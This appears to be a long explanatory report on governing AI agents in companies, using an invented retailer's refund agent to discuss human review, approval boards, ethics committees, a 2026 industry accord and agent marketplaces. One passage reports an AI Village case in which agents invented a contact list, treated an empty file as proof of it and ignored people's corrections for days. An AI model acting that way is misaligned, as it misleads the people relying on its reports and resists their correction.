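- A second refund on the same order goes to a clerk if it takes the total above $50.
- The system converts a refund in euros to dollars before applying the cap.

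Someone other than the engineer would run these examples against the payment system and rerun them whenever the rule or the system changed. The replayed attacks that Sure recommends can show that a control holds, but the examples are also needed because a control can hold perfectly while enforcing the wrong rule.

Some instructions, such as "be generous to loyal customers", are never turned into code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a "specification-execution gap" between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running. The board could replace the instruction about loyal customers with a coded rule, such as a higher cap for customers of more than five years, but would lose some flexibility.

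Agents can also fail without breaking any rule. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one made up a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Creating a file and searching for a document are ordinary actions, so a filter for forbidden actions would have let all of this through.

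The retailer should therefore have people check a random sample of ordinary actions as well as the exceptions. If one action in 200 is wrong in a way that no rule catches, a sample of 50 a day will include a case about every four days. This is slow, but it could reveal a type of mistake that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

### When approvals become routine clicks

Reid and colleagues describe how the clerks who handle exceptions can stop paying attention. They come to trust the automated output, tire from repeated requests, and start approving by reflex. Over time they may lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Nothing looks wrong from outside, since a person still approves every action.

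Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many cases each person reviews in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds the limit, the firm slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. They also suggest recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers overrule the agent. A firm could then spot, for example, a clerk who approves 180 refunds in a morning at a few seconds each, which is too fast for a useful review.

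The most direct test is to plant errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the retailer adds 20 false claims to the queue and the clerks reject 12. This suggests they catch 60 percent of bad claims, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 36 to 81 percent. The retailer would need to keep planting errors for months to get a reliable number, and it would have to ensure that no planted claim led to a real payment.

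Reid and colleagues also propose leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep their skills. The effect of these recommendations in firms that run agents remains to be measured. They suggest that a board meeting monthly could set the reviewers' workload limit, look at the results of the planted errors, and lower an agent's autonomy level if its supervisors can't keep up.

### What change boards did for software

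Software teams have already tried approval by committee, through the change advisory boards mentioned earlier. Researchers have surveyed software staff about these boards since 2014, mostly in studies of DevOps, a movement that brings developers and operations staff together to release small changes often.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* surveyed more than 9,200 technical professionals from 110 countries. IT performance was lower where an outside board had to approve releases. This measure combined how often teams released software, how long a change took to go live, and how fast teams recovered from failures. Two of these measure speed, so a process that makes teams wait will almost inevitably lower the score. The boards had no effect on recovery speed and a negligible effect on the number of failed changes. The finding on failed changes is more informative, because such boards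 are meant to prevent failures.

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research team that now belongs to Google Cloud, reported a similar result in *Accelerate* (2019). Almost 1,000 people answered its survey that year, and those whose organisations required formal approval by an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failed changes. Its data also fitted the idea that extra approvals slow teams down, so that they release bigger batches, which fail more often. However, people who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

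One sentence in the 2019 report seems to contradict this. It describes earlier research as showing that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that it was associated with fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, given the 2014 report. A blog post by Octopus Deploy, *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, reports that a 2018 book, also called *Accelerate*, analysed the surveys from 2014 to 2017 and found no correlation between heavyweight approval and failure rates. Octopus Deploy sells software for releasing software.

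These surveys can't show that boards cause poor performance. They compare different organisations at one point in time, so poor performance could instead lead to boards. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Other factors could also explain the link, since banks and hospitals may have both more boards and older systems. Neither survey used a random sample. DORA spread its questionnaire through its own and its sponsors' contacts and social media, and says its respondents probably work in places that already know DevOps. DevOps supporters tend to dislike such boards. The link between approvals and performance was also one of the weaker ones in DORA's statistical model. Still, the two surveys, five years apart, found no sign that approving every change in a meeting prevents many failures, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

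*Implementing technology change*, a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers more than one million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, an average of 35,000 per firm (King, *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*). Change boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes that the FCA reviewed, and some boards hadn't rejected a single one, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*FCA publishes technology change management review*, 2021).

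These boards may well have had more to review than the invented retailer's board. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that major changes caused 2,600 incidents and had a failure rate of 3.8 percent, which implies about 68,000 major changes. A million changes of all kinds, at 35,000 per firm, means about 29 firms, so each made very roughly 2,400 major changes a year. If most of those went to a board, its members can't have looked closely at many of them.

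A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, because teams may fix or drop their weakest proposals before the meeting. But Osborne Clarke reports that the boards often approved changes without any challenge. It adds that most firms had told the FCA they were confident in their ability to assess risks, but that the FCA's wider findings didn't support this. Firms may also overrate themselves in surveys of how well they govern their agents.

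In the FCA's figures, major changes caused incidents more than twice as often as changes in general (3.8 against 1.6 percent). Firms send major changes to boards, so a higher incident rate among the changes that boards review doesn't show that boards cause incidents. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, reports that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had higher success rates. This favours governance in general, though those firms may simply have been better run.

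Forrester's *The New Change Management* offers a way to reconcile these results. The research company found that effective change management was associated with higher system availability. Sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was not linked to availability, failure rates or business results. This supports sorting changes by risk, and is consistent with a board that reviews only the dangerous ones.

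DORA now recommends much the same division of work as the reply to Bain's objection. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues review each change, automated tests look for faults, and the board coordinates teams and settles larger trade-offs, such as whether releasing a product early is worth the risk. This is a reasonable model for an agent governance board, but agents differ from ordinary software in two ways. A colleague can review a ten-line change to a program by reading it, but nobody can review a new language model that way. A bad software release also often causes an outage that people notice, while Bain warns of an agent that "appears to be working but isn't". An agent that wrongly refuses one claim in 20 would fit this description. Agents therefore need more checking after approval than most software does, but approval boards have traditionally done their work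 beforehand.

### Oversight in public agencies

Oversight was also weakest after approval in the one interview study of agent oversight in public bodies. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipality. The officials said they consulted the data protection or security units when a project started, used new data or entered a new stage. They did not generally treat oversight as continuing once a system was running.

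Several of these units could veto a project, and officials often described the relationship as adversarial. Some said they reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the units, which can raise a unit's approval rate. Officials who worked in mixed teams, where oversight staff helped run the project, reported more success. Only one of the six mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority.

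Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agencies should coordinate oversight centrally but leave most of it to the departments that use the agents. They argue that agents would produce so many events that passing each one to a separate unit would cost too much. However, their interviewees complained that staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw extra duties as a burden. Giving these staff oversight duties could just move the overload from the board to them.

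The study is small, and Schmitz and colleagues say that its results don't transfer directly to other countries' administrations. All six officials came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably know and care more about AI than most of their colleagues. They described oversight of digital projects in general, and the researchers inferred what this means for agents. The study is good evidence of how approval can go wrong, but it provides almost no information about how often this happens.

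### What surveys of firms have counted

Surveys of firms are far larger, but they cover governance in general. Deloitte's 2026 survey asked whether firms have mature governance for agents, and GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Shows AI Adoption Racing Ahead of Governance Readiness* gives its sample size. For *The State of AI 2026* (2026), Osterman Research asked what firms can see of their staff's AI use. AvePoint, which sells software for governing data and AI, commissioned that study. IBM asked technology executives how much control they have, and Rallies' *IBM Study* (2026) summarises the answers.

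| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | More than 3,200 senior business and IT leaders worldwide | About 80% lack mature governance for agents, such as clear limits, live monitoring and audit trails |
| Osterman Research, for AvePoint | 750 enterprise leaders | 21.1% can't account for unsanctioned agent activity |
| IBM, as summarised by Rallies | 2,000 technology executives, January to April 2026 | About two thirds answer for AI systems they don't fully control; 70% say teams deploy technology faster than IT can monitor it |

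None of these figures shows how many firms have an agent governance board. Estimates of how many have good governance vary with the question asked. Deloitte's result implies that about 20 percent of firms have mature governance for agents, while BCG's index puts full governance and controls at 5 percent. In a July 2025 poll by the software company AuditBoard, 25 percent had fully implemented a governance programme for AI of any kind, according to Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* (2026). Ransbotham and colleagues report that 58 percent of the organisations furthest ahead with agents expect their governance structures to change within three years, but that could mean a new board, a new platform or less oversight.

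ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, asked respondents how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Its *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports that 56 percent didn't know and 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour. At the retailer, losses from a faulty refund agent would keep growing until someone stopped it. As a modest first task, a board could have each agent's owner switch the agent off as a drill and time how long it takes. Bain makes a similar recommendation, since it doesn't count an untested way of stopping an agent as a control.

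### The comparison nobody has made

No study comparing harm in firms with and without an agent governance board has turned up, though one may exist. The closest result is from IBM, which found that organisations that "embed control" in their AI systems reported 25 percent fewer incidents, according to Rallies. The figures are executives' own reports, and embedded controls are closer to Bain's platform than to a board. Better-run firms could also have both more controls and fewer incidents.

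A new board would probably encourage staff to report mistakes, so recorded incidents could rise while actual harm fell. A useful study would therefore measure outcomes using records the board doesn't influence, such as wrong payments found in an independent audit, customer complaints and the cost of repairs.

A large company with many business units could run such a study on its own. It would first put the same runtime controls in every unit, then bring units under the board in random order, perhaps a quarter of them every three months. It could then compare units under the board with units still waiting to join. Because all units would have the same controls, a difference in harm would show what the board adds to those controls, which is what Bain and the advocates of boards disagree about. Some of the benefit might spread to the waiting units as staff talk to each other, which would make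 the board look less useful than it is.

Comparing firms that have a board with firms that don't would need a large sample. The organisations in IBM's survey averaged 54 agent incidents in the past year, about nine of them (17 percent) high-severity. If all firms faced the same risk, a study of about 25 firms with a board and 25 without would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent drop in high-severity incidents over a year. But a bank and a clothing retailer face very different risks, so the study would need many more firms, or several years of records from before each board started.

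The study would also have to record how much work the agents do, because a board can always reduce harm by refusing agents or limiting them to drafting. Measuring harm per completed task, delays, and the number of unregistered agents that staff run anyway would show whether the board made agents safer or just made the firm use fewer of them.

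## How does such a board differ from a company ethics committee?

An ethics committee usually considers whether an AI project fits the company's principles, and in most companies it can only give advice. An agent governance board would decide which agents run and what they may do. Companies were forming ethics committees for AI years before anyone proposed agent boards, and the two overlap enough that a firm with a committee could reasonably ask why it also needs a board.

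### Committees inside companies and councils outside them

According to *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025), a typical AI ethics committee includes ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, data scientists and business leaders, and sometimes people from outside the company. It writes the company's AI principles, reviews projects, recommends changes and investigates complaints. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), which lists Adobe and Sony among the companies with such a committee, defines it as a more powerful body that approves and monitors AI projects. But when the catalogue describes a review, the committee gives the project team "feedback and guidance", which the team can ignore.

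Microsoft's AETHER committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leadership. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that it has 20 members and regularly invites engineers to its working groups, though Microsoft may have changed this arrangement in the three years since. The paper also describes an internal review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

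Other companies consult outsiders, such as the software company SAP, which has both an external advisory board and an internal committee, according to *SCOR* (2025). Meta's Oversight Board is the only ethics board that Schuett and colleagues found to have binding powers. Meta pays several years of funding in advance into a trust, which funds a company that contracts the board's 22 members, so Meta can't easily cut off the money after a decision it dislikes. The board costs about $20 million a year. It can overrule Meta on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram, but not on which AI systems Meta builds.

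### Research ethics committees

Universities and hospitals have a much older kind of committee that reviews research on people, called an institutional review board in the United States. Congress made these boards a condition of federal health research funding in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease.

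The Common Rule, a federal regulation, requires researchers to get approval from an institutional review board before a study begins. The board must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest can answer questions about a study but can't help decide on it. The board can demand changes, refuse a study, or suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm. A university's management can't approve a study that the board has refused, though it may block one that the board has approved. Company ethics committees rarely have similar protection against being overruled.

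These boards review only research, though, so a retailer that simply puts a refund agent to work would have no reason to consult one. Under the Common Rule, they also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results as risks of the study. A board could therefore protect the volunteers who test a surveillance tool without discussing whether anyone should build it. Stanford University has tried to fill this gap with a separate review of a project's effects on society, which researchers must complete before they receive certain grants.

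### Google's council of 2019

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (26 March 2019). Its eight members would meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. According to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019), the council's role was to make recommendations. Walker's announcement gave it no power to stop a product.

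Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter opposing Kay Coles James's place on the company's AI ethics council, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the employees objected to her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council. Google ended it on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and Walker's post now opens with a note that the council "can't function as we wanted".

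The council apparently never had time to give Google any advice to reject, so the case is better evidence about how companies appoint outsiders and how quickly they can drop them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), Google hoped the group would help it avoid press scandals and employee protests, but both followed within days.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should pick the first members, since choosing them takes time and expertise. Such a committee might have helped Google, but any outside group that represents a broad public will include people whom some staff strongly oppose.

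### Axon's drones

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials that advised it for about three years. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, according to Schuett and colleagues, and the board held two official meetings a year. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did the board's research and drafted its reports.

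In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credit the board with helping keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media. They also say they always knew their role was advisory and that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

In spring 2022 the board considered a pilot study of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used them only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls it would need, and they had begun work on a public report.

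On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places in advance, with AI surveillance to guide them. The board had spent more than a year on Taser drones without considering them as an answer to mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023). The members say that they pleaded with the company to pull back and that Axon bypassed its own commitment to consult them. Fortune (2022) reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had already put the idea in a book in 2019.

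The nine resigned on 6 June and Axon halted the plan, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). (Schuett and colleagues count 11 members on the board, but the vote implies 12.) The board's advice alone had not stopped the plan. The public resignations probably had more effect, although many other people were criticising the plan and Axon might have halted it anyway. Later that year the company set up a new council, which comments on a limited number of its products.

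The Google and Axon cases are well known because they went wrong. A committee that quietly persuades a company to drop a product leaves little trace, so we can't infer from these two cases how often ethics boards fail.

### Binding decisions, information and launch dates

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making, and resources. They reason from examples and don't measure what any board achieved. They write mainly for companies that develop advanced AI, though they expect other firms to benefit.

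Their most useful comparison is between boards inside and outside the company. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, and its members have less to fear from management. But the board relies on the company for information, and the company may withhold facts or bury them in long documents. Members of an internal board can find things out by asking colleagues. However, senior management can disband the board at will, its decisions are very hard to make legally binding, and members who argue for unpopular measures have little protection.

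For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied how this works in practice. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops. They found a gap between the firms' published principles and their daily work. Colleagues were mostly friendly towards the ethics staff but often didn't act on their recommendations, for three reasons:

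- Product managers controlled time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review only when a launch was close.
- Firms rewarded staff for meeting targets such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff could rarely prove a benefit in those terms.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months.

Speaking up was also risky. One interviewee had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore lean towards people with a grievance, though it probably misses some staff with the most to lose.

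Later work hasn't overturned this picture. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals in the United States and reports that ethics teams are new and small enough for contractors and volunteers to play significant roles. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares company cases and concludes from Google's that ethical governance can exist without always having operational authority. It relies on public documents alone, so it would miss anything a committee stopped in private. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work. Interviews and surveys of this kind record how staff see their work, but they are a poor way to measure whether a committee reduced harm.

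### The three bodies side by side

The first column below covers company committees and advisory councils, the second follows the US rules, and the third describes a board that works as its proponents intend.

| | Company ethics committee | Research ethics committee | Agent governance board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | AI projects, products and principles | Studies on people | Each agent's purpose, access and autonomy level |
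| When | At no fixed point, often just before launch | Before a study starts, then periodically for riskier studies | Before release and after significant changes or incidents |
| Power to stop | Usually none; Meta's Oversight Board can overrule decisions about content | Can refuse or suspend a study, and management can't approve what it refuses | Can refuse or withdraw an agent, and software can enforce this, but executives could overrule it |
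| Independence | Employees, or outsiders whom the company picks and often pays | At least one member with no other tie to the institution | Employees only, in most proposals |
| Access to information | Good for employees; outsiders depend on the company | The study plan and consent forms | The agent register, test results and logs |
| Publicity | From none to published reports | Usually private | Usually private |

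### What an agent board gains

Schuett and colleagues treat internal boards as weak because nobody can legally enforce their decisions. An agent board can enforce its decisions by controlling access to company systems. If the retailer's payment system accepts instructions only from agents on the register, a product manager with a launch date can't use a refused agent to make payments, even if they would have ignored an ethics committee's recommendation.

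The people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted much of what an agent board would have, including mandatory early review and the authority to require changes before a launch. They also described engineers who, when shown a fairness test, asked whether the pass mark was 80 or 85 percent and often got no clear answer. An agent board can give a team an exact limit, such as a $50 cap.

This power constrains departments much better than it constrains top executives. Axon's chief executive had only announced a plan, so there was no running system to switch off. A chief executive can also order an engineer to put an agent on the register. The retailer could record every such order and send it to the directors, which would at least make overruling the board uncomfortable.

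Schuett and colleagues suggest a stronger rule for ethics boards, under which directors could overrule a decision only with at least as large a majority as the ethics board's. If an agent board under this rule refused an agent by five votes to two, or 71 percent, a board of ten directors would need eight votes to approve the agent.

### What it may lose

Suppose the retailer's marketing team proposes a second agent that reads each customer's old messages, estimates how likely that person is to complain, and offers a $10 voucher instead of a $40 refund to people who will probably accept it. The agent never spends more than $50, and staff can replace a voucher with a refund at any time. Under the exposure formula used earlier, it looks safer than the refund agent because less money leaves the firm.

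A lawyer on the board might object that customers have a legal right to the refund. That objection would not apply if the agent only handled goodwill payments, which the retailer doesn't owe. The remaining problem is that the agent gives people less because they are polite or unsure of their rights. An ethics committee would be expected to discuss this, but an agent board that checks access, tests and spending limits could approve the agent without anyone raising it. Several people Ali and colleagues interviewed recalled cases where the right answer had been not to use AI for a feature at all, and a form about permissions is unlikely to lead a board to that answer.

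The retailer should probably add a question about fairness to the form, but the marketing team would answer it, and everyone who read the answer would work for the retailer. No one on the board would lose money to the voucher agent. Employees would also find it harder to resign in protest, which seems to have worked at Axon, because an outside adviser who resigns gives up a small fee, while an employee may lose a career.

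An outside member could still be useful to a retailer, even though Axon's advisers met only twice a year, far too seldom to follow 300 agents, and Google's council fell apart over its membership before it could do any work. A retailer has an easier choice than Google had, because the people its agents affect are mostly its customers. Someone from a consumer advice organisation would know what a customer with a refused claim goes through, and would be less likely than a national political figure to provoke a staff petition. At Axon's rates, one such member would cost $15,000 a year before travel.

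### The accord of September 2026

Six technology companies have since agreed to a different kind of outside check. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signed page, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

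- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

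The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Under the reported terms, companies don't have to publish the auditors' findings.

At a later meeting with officials, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on the directors' committee is softer, as each company "will aim to" have it meet by that date.

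It is unclear how far any of this applies beyond the six companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the text refers to companies that deploy advanced models as well as those that train them. The retailer would count as a deployer if its refund agent ran on such a model, but it hasn't signed anything, and the law firm says it is not yet clear whether deployers will adopt the accord. The summary also warns that the six companies' plan to meet and set standards together may raise antitrust concerns.

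A retailer could copy the structure without signing. An outside auditor could try to get a $60 refund past the cap and report the result to a committee of directors, giving the directors information that hadn't passed through management. That would address one of the main weaknesses that Schuett and colleagues see in boards that depend on the company for their facts. It wouldn't help with the voucher agent, because an auditor checking whether controls work would find that this agent does exactly what the retailer approved.

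### Splitting the questions between two bodies

The retailer could keep both bodies and give them different jobs. An ethics committee with some outside members would decide which kinds of use are acceptable, such as whether any agent may treat customers differently based on how likely they are to complain. The agent board would apply those decisions to individual agents, along with its own limits on access and spending. The prohibited lane among BCG's review lanes, described earlier, often rests on a policy written in advance, which the ethics committee could write.

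This would also keep the committee's workload small. If the retailer's 300 agents fell into 20 kinds of use (an invented number), a committee that met four times a year could review them all in a year at five per meeting. It wouldn't need to see model updates or new spending caps, but it would need to hear about a new kind of use before the agent went live, since Ali and colleagues found that late reviews cause most of the resentment and can change the least.

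The weak point is how agents are sorted between the two bodies. The marketing team could honestly register the voucher agent under "refunds", a use the committee approved long ago, and then neither body would discuss what is new about it. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it, and two boards could rely on each other in the same way. Letting the outside members read the agent register and call in any agent for review would reduce this risk, but it would also show outsiders a good deal about how the business works.

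## How would an agent marketplace work inside a firm and between firms?

Firms and vendors use "agent marketplace" for three things: a firm's own catalogue of vetted agents, a store that a cloud or software company runs for many firms, and a market in which agents themselves bid for work. The retailer could set up a catalogue or buy from a store today, but the bidding market described below is still a design.

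### A catalogue, a store and a bidding market

The internal catalogue Deloitte describes would hold agents the firm built and agents it bought and vetted. The firm would keep audit logs and track versions so that it could restore an earlier one. In an external store, the supplier, the store's operator and the buyer are usually separate companies. Deloitte expects many firms to use both, buying agents from trusted suppliers but running them under their own controls.

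Google already combines internal and external agent marketplaces on one screen. Google Cloud's *Browse agents with Agent Gallery* describes a gallery inside Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI app for workplaces, that contains agents from Google, colleagues and outside suppliers. Staff can request an outside agent, which appears under "From your organization" once an administrator approves the request. Colleagues' agents appear under the same heading, so staff can't tell from it whether a supplier or a colleague made an agent. The guide describes an approval step for outside agents but none for agents that colleagues share.

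*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes the bidding market. If the retailer took part, it might post a disputed claim as a job, and "Producer Agents" from other companies would bid to handle it. An agent's reliability score would decide whether it could bid. Software contracts on a blockchain would fix the terms, each result would be independently checked before release, and an agent that broke the rules would lose a deposit. The paper's main example, settling payments between countries, exists only as a design. The paper's author works for the foundation behind the $NETX token, which the design uses for deposits.

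Nobody at the retailer would choose the agent in such a market, so the board would have to approve the conditions for bidding, such as the minimum score and the largest claim an outside agent could handle.

### What the supplier submits

Suppose the retailer wants to buy its refund agent from a small software company that sells through Google's store. The steps for this come mainly from *A developer's guide to publishing agents in Gemini Enterprise* (Walia and Dantas, 2026). Walia works for Google and Dantas for Lovable, a supplier whose agent the guide uses as its example.

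The software company first joins Google's partner network, accepts a vendor agreement and asks its Google representative to nominate the agent. Amazon Web Services says it asks sellers for bank and tax details and, in some regions, runs a "Know Your Customer" identity check like a bank's. These steps establish whom the retailer would be paying, which helps if it later needs to complain.

The company then submits an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills, its internet address and its *scopes*, which are the permissions it will ask for. Walia and Dantas give the example of permission to retrieve a user's email address. The refund agent's card might list "read orders" and "create refunds". Both entries could be accurate, but they leave out what the board most wants to know, which is how large a refund the agent can make. "Create refunds" covers a payment of $5 or $5,000.

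### What the store checks

Google reviews the product description, price and technical integration separately, and also validates the Agent Card. According to Google Cloud's *Publish your AI agent*, testing starts only after the agent has passed all these checks. Walia and Dantas write that the final review covers functionality, security and the pricing model.

Thomas (2026), a Google vice-president, reports in *Enabling the agentic enterprise* that every featured agent also passes a "strict four-step evaluation" of basic functionality, output accuracy, autonomous execution and enterprise standards. The article promotes the store. None of these Google publications gives the test cases, the pass marks or the number of agents Google has turned away, so "output accuracy" for a refund agent could mean that it found the right order in ten demonstration claims or in ten thousand real ones.

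Buyers might also read too much into the word "validated". Google Cloud uses it for agents it has validated for integration with Gemini Enterprise and with Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents exchange messages and tasks. An agent that integrates correctly could still make mistakes in its work, such as refunding the wrong customers.

Microsoft relaunched its marketplace in 2025 with more than 3,000 AI apps and agents, a figure that doesn't show how many are agents. Its general rules, in a policy document from Microsoft (2024) that still carries an August 2024 date but covers newer products, require that:

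- the listing describes the product and its limitations accurately
- the product delivers what the listing promises
- the product runs no code that a customer wouldn't reasonably expect from the listing
- the supplier reports suspected security incidents at the earliest opportunity
- the supplier provides whatever Microsoft needs to test the product

Microsoft adds separate requirements for agents. The general rules are standards of conduct, and they include no pass marks or figures for refusals.

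Amazon's store has had a category for agents since July 2025. Suppliers can deliver an agent as a container, which is a packaged copy of software that a buyer can run. Amazon's technical requirements for these containers cover matters such as which network port they use. They ensure that the container will run but don't test whether the agent makes good decisions. In April 2026 AWS added security policies for online software, covering data protection, vulnerability management and how suppliers respond to incidents.

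### Labels and descriptions

Deloitte's internal catalogue would list each agent's usage figures and feedback alongside its labels, including its risk level. Public stores also label agents, but mostly for search. Amazon groups agents by business use, such as customer service or data analysis. Microsoft lets a supplier choose up to two categories and write a summary of up to 100 characters.

The Agent Card fields that Walia and Dantas describe don't include a risk level, which is reasonable because risk depends on how the buyer uses the agent. The same refund agent is low-risk at a shop where it drafts replies and much riskier at one where it pays customers. The retailer's board would have to assign the risk level itself before adding the agent to the firm's own catalogue.

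Suppliers write the descriptions, sometimes with the help of software. AWS (2026) offers sellers an AI assistant that drafts a listing from their websites and case studies, optimises it for search and gives it a quality score. The score measures how closely the listing meets the standards that "drive buyer engagement", so an agent that handles refunds badly could still have a high-scoring listing.

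*AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes a label that outside bodies would have to confirm, each signing the parts it knows about. The label would have ten sections, including the underlying model, permissions, compliance and performance. In Grogan's example, a financial firm hires an agent to prepare regulatory reports. A compliance consultancy has signed for the agent's knowledge of the rules, and a cybersecurity company has signed for its security. Each fact would have an expiry date, and the buyer would add its own limits.

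This would give the retailer more than the supplier's word. But a digital signature proves only who signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement can still be wrong, particularly if the supplier pays the signer and can choose a more lenient one next time. The label would be most useful if it also named the test, the version and the date, so the retailer could repeat the test.

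### The buyer's own approval

In Google's store, the retailer's billing administrator would buy the agent, a technical administrator would register it and decide who may use it, and each clerk would then log in to the supplier's system and authorise the agent. Microsoft similarly lets an administrator publish a requested agent to the firm's staff, reject it, block it later or give it a new owner, and shows the administrator the agent's capabilities, data sources and custom actions.

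None of these people is responsible for deciding whether the agent should pay refunds. The billing administrator manages spending, and the technical administrator may not know what a suspicious refund looks like. At a firm without a governance board, the second gate could be one person giving approval between other tasks.

The governance board would decide first, and the marketplace administrator would approve only agents with a decision on file. The catalogue entry could then include the owner's name and the operating envelope the board approved, including the $50 cap. The firm's agent register would list every agent, including refused and withdrawn ones, while the catalogue would show staff only the agents they may request.

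Walia and Dantas explain that users may authorise an agent to act on their behalf. The board would need to check that such an agent doesn't pay refunds under a clerk's name, which is the identity problem described earlier.

### What each gate can see

The two reviews overlap less than their names suggest, because the store reviews a product for thousands of possible buyers while the board reviews one use of it.

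| Question about the refund agent | The store's review | The retailer's board |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the supplier? | Checks this at registration | Can check references and the contract |
| What permissions does it ask for? | Sees the declared scopes | Sees the declared scopes and controls what it grants |
| How did it do in the store's tests? | Knows the results | May see only that it passed |
| Does it handle this retailer's claims correctly? | Can't tell | Can find out through a trial |
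| Does it conflict with the retailer's other agents? | Can't tell | Can check the register |
| Have other customers had problems? | May receive bug and incident reports | Can read public reports and ask other customers |
| What will the supplier change next month? | Knows only what the supplier submits | Knows only what the supplier discloses |
| Does it make a rare mistake that no test covers? | Can't tell | Can't tell until an audit finds one |

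The retailer could answer its fourth question before signing a long contract. AWS lets sellers offer free trials of agents that run on the sellers' own servers. The retailer could give the agent 500 of last year's claims, let it recommend decisions without paying any claims, and compare its answers with the correct ones. If it gets five wrong, its error rate in the trial is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent, even if last year's claims are typical of this year's. For an agent handling 100,000 claims a year, that range is about 300 to 2,300 mistakes.

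A trial on the supplier's servers means sending customers' data to the supplier, so the retailer should remove names and addresses first. The retailer could instead run the agent in a container. AWS's *AI agent products* describes both options, with the container running in the buyer's own AWS environment. The data then stays in that environment unless the agent sends it to a language model elsewhere.

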